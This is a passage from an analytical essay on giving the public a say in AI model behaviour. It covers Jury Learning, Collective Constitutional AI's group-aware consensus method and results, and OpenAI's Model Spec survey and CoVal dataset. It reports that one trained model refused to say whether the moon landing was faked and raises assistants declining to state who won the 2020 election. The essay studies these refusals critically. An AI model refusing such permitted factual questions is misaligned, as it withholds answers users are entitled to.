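Critics worry that the public may not know enough. Coyne's example of a question the public should have authority over is whether an assistant should state who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He acknowledges that there is a fact about who won but argues that refusing to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy. His position is easiest to defend if the public decides only whether the assistant answers and the answer itself is based on evidence, because otherwise a majority could vote for a falsehood.

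Majority rule can also make the same minority lose every time. Coyne notes that people find majority rule easier to accept when they vote on many issues and expect to win some of them. That doesn't help a group that disagrees with the majority on most issues. A developer can give such groups more weight or require support from several groups, but then it has to choose which groups count.

The worry about responsibility is harder to answer. A company could let a panel of the public decide and remain liable for the results. But a company that has to pay for the panel's mistakes will want the power to veto its decisions, and if the company has that power, the panel is only an adviser.

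### Jury learning

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that requires a developer to choose whose views count. The developer specifies a jury by setting how many seats go to people with particular characteristics. The system fills those seats with labelers drawn at random from a dataset labeled by people from different groups, then predicts how each would judge a new example. It repeats this for many juries, averages the predicted judgments within each, and takes the median of those averages.

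For example, a developer judging whether an online comment is toxic could give half the seats on a jury to women. If three such juries had average toxicity scores of 2.6, 3.1 and 3.3, the result would be the median, 3.1. Using the median limits the effect of an unusual jury.

Gordon and colleagues, in a passage Coyne quotes, write that a toxicity classifier's measured performance drops when the test properly accounts for labels from groups outside the majority. They conclude that no classifier can satisfy everyone, so developers have to choose whom to satisfy. The lower score needn't mean the classifier is worse, because a test that treats only the majority's view as correct doesn't count disagreement with other groups as error.

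Coyne cites jury learning as a clear case of authority, but it doesn't meet his own conditions. The developer allocates the seats and could change them until it gets the verdict it wants, and the jurors are predictions of how people would vote. The developer still decides who sits on the jury, though the system usefully makes that choice visible.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, let members of the public write the principles for a model. They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't match by race because the survey company's tools didn't support it. After data problems in a pilot, they also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. They assumed this wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But the other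 42% may want different things from an assistant.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything that a constitution couldn't change, which left 275 statements.

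The software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement *s*, the researchers multiplied the groups' rates of agreement:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B}, s)$$

They call this group-aware consensus (GAC). A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. A statement with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74 and pass. One with 90% support in the larger group and 80% in the smaller would score 0.72 and fail, although its overall support would also be about 86%.

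*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as more democratic than a constitution written by a developer, but also as a kind of majority rule. The second description is only partly fair, because a majority couldn't pass a statement that the smaller group mostly rejected. However, this safeguard gives much less protection to people too few to form their own group.

The researchers still made many decisions. They set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for a model. Half of the concepts in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. It put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

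The team then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models scored almost identically on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. People who compared the models' answers found no significant difference in helpfulness but a 22-point difference on a second scale, meaning one model would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels that scale "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it isn't clear which model was safer.

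The public model explained why scientists accept that the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while the other model refused to answer. But on surveys of political opinion, the public model's answers were slightly less similar to Americans' answers than the other model's were, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined to give opinions more often. If so, the model may have been doing what the public asked, since people can want an impartial assistant without wanting one that shares their views.

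The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but not how closely the model followed the public's wishes. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet tested how far such a model follows a particular principle. Participants also didn't decide what should happen when their principles conflict, so those cases were left to the model. Both models learned helpfulness from the same human preference data, so the public had no say in that part of the training.

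### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their ranking.

Participants didn't read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. If this figure counts pairs of answers, where chance agreement would be 50%, the chance-corrected score is about 0.60. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

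That figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it read the Spec, which could have raised the agreement. The average also doesn't show how the disagreement was distributed. A fifth of participants might have disagreed on every topic, or most might have disagreed on a few.

A researcher and a reasoning model then each proposed changes to the Spec, based on where participants and the model disagreed most. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial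 support among participants, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults, which participants had supported. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibit individualized campaign messages, even if a person reviews them first.

OpenAI had a good reason to overrule participants on political targeting, because the participants had ranked answers to individual prompts and nobody had asked them to consider the effects of mass persuasion. But OpenAI could have explained the risk and asked them again. It didn't check its final proposals with them either, so it is unclear whether they would have accepted its reasons or recognised their own views in the changes.

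In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence about the public's views, and OpenAI kept the authority. The company was open about rejecting some of their preferences and about doubts over the legitimacy of the process, so its account of the survey is hard to call misattribution. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* comes closer to misattribution because it presents such exercises as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. The company can reject the results of a survey, so the survey gives the public influence but not control.

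OpenAI's researchers have since published another part of the data from the same participants, who rated six ready-made criteria for answers to each prompt and could also write and rate their own (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). After the researchers removed unusable entries, the full version kept about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including some that contradict each other. A shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt.

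The shorter version is easier to use but can hide disagreement. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to include Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The shorter version includes neither criterion. The researchers acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among the people they surveyed.

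They tested both versions on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 297 of whom hadn't taken part before. When the criteria favoured one answer over another, an individual participant agreed a little over 60% of the time. The criteria matched the order of the group's average ranking for about 75% of pairs, so they predict the group's average preference better than an individual's. Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants' views and not OpenAI's, so a developer that uses them still has to decide which ones its assistant should follow.
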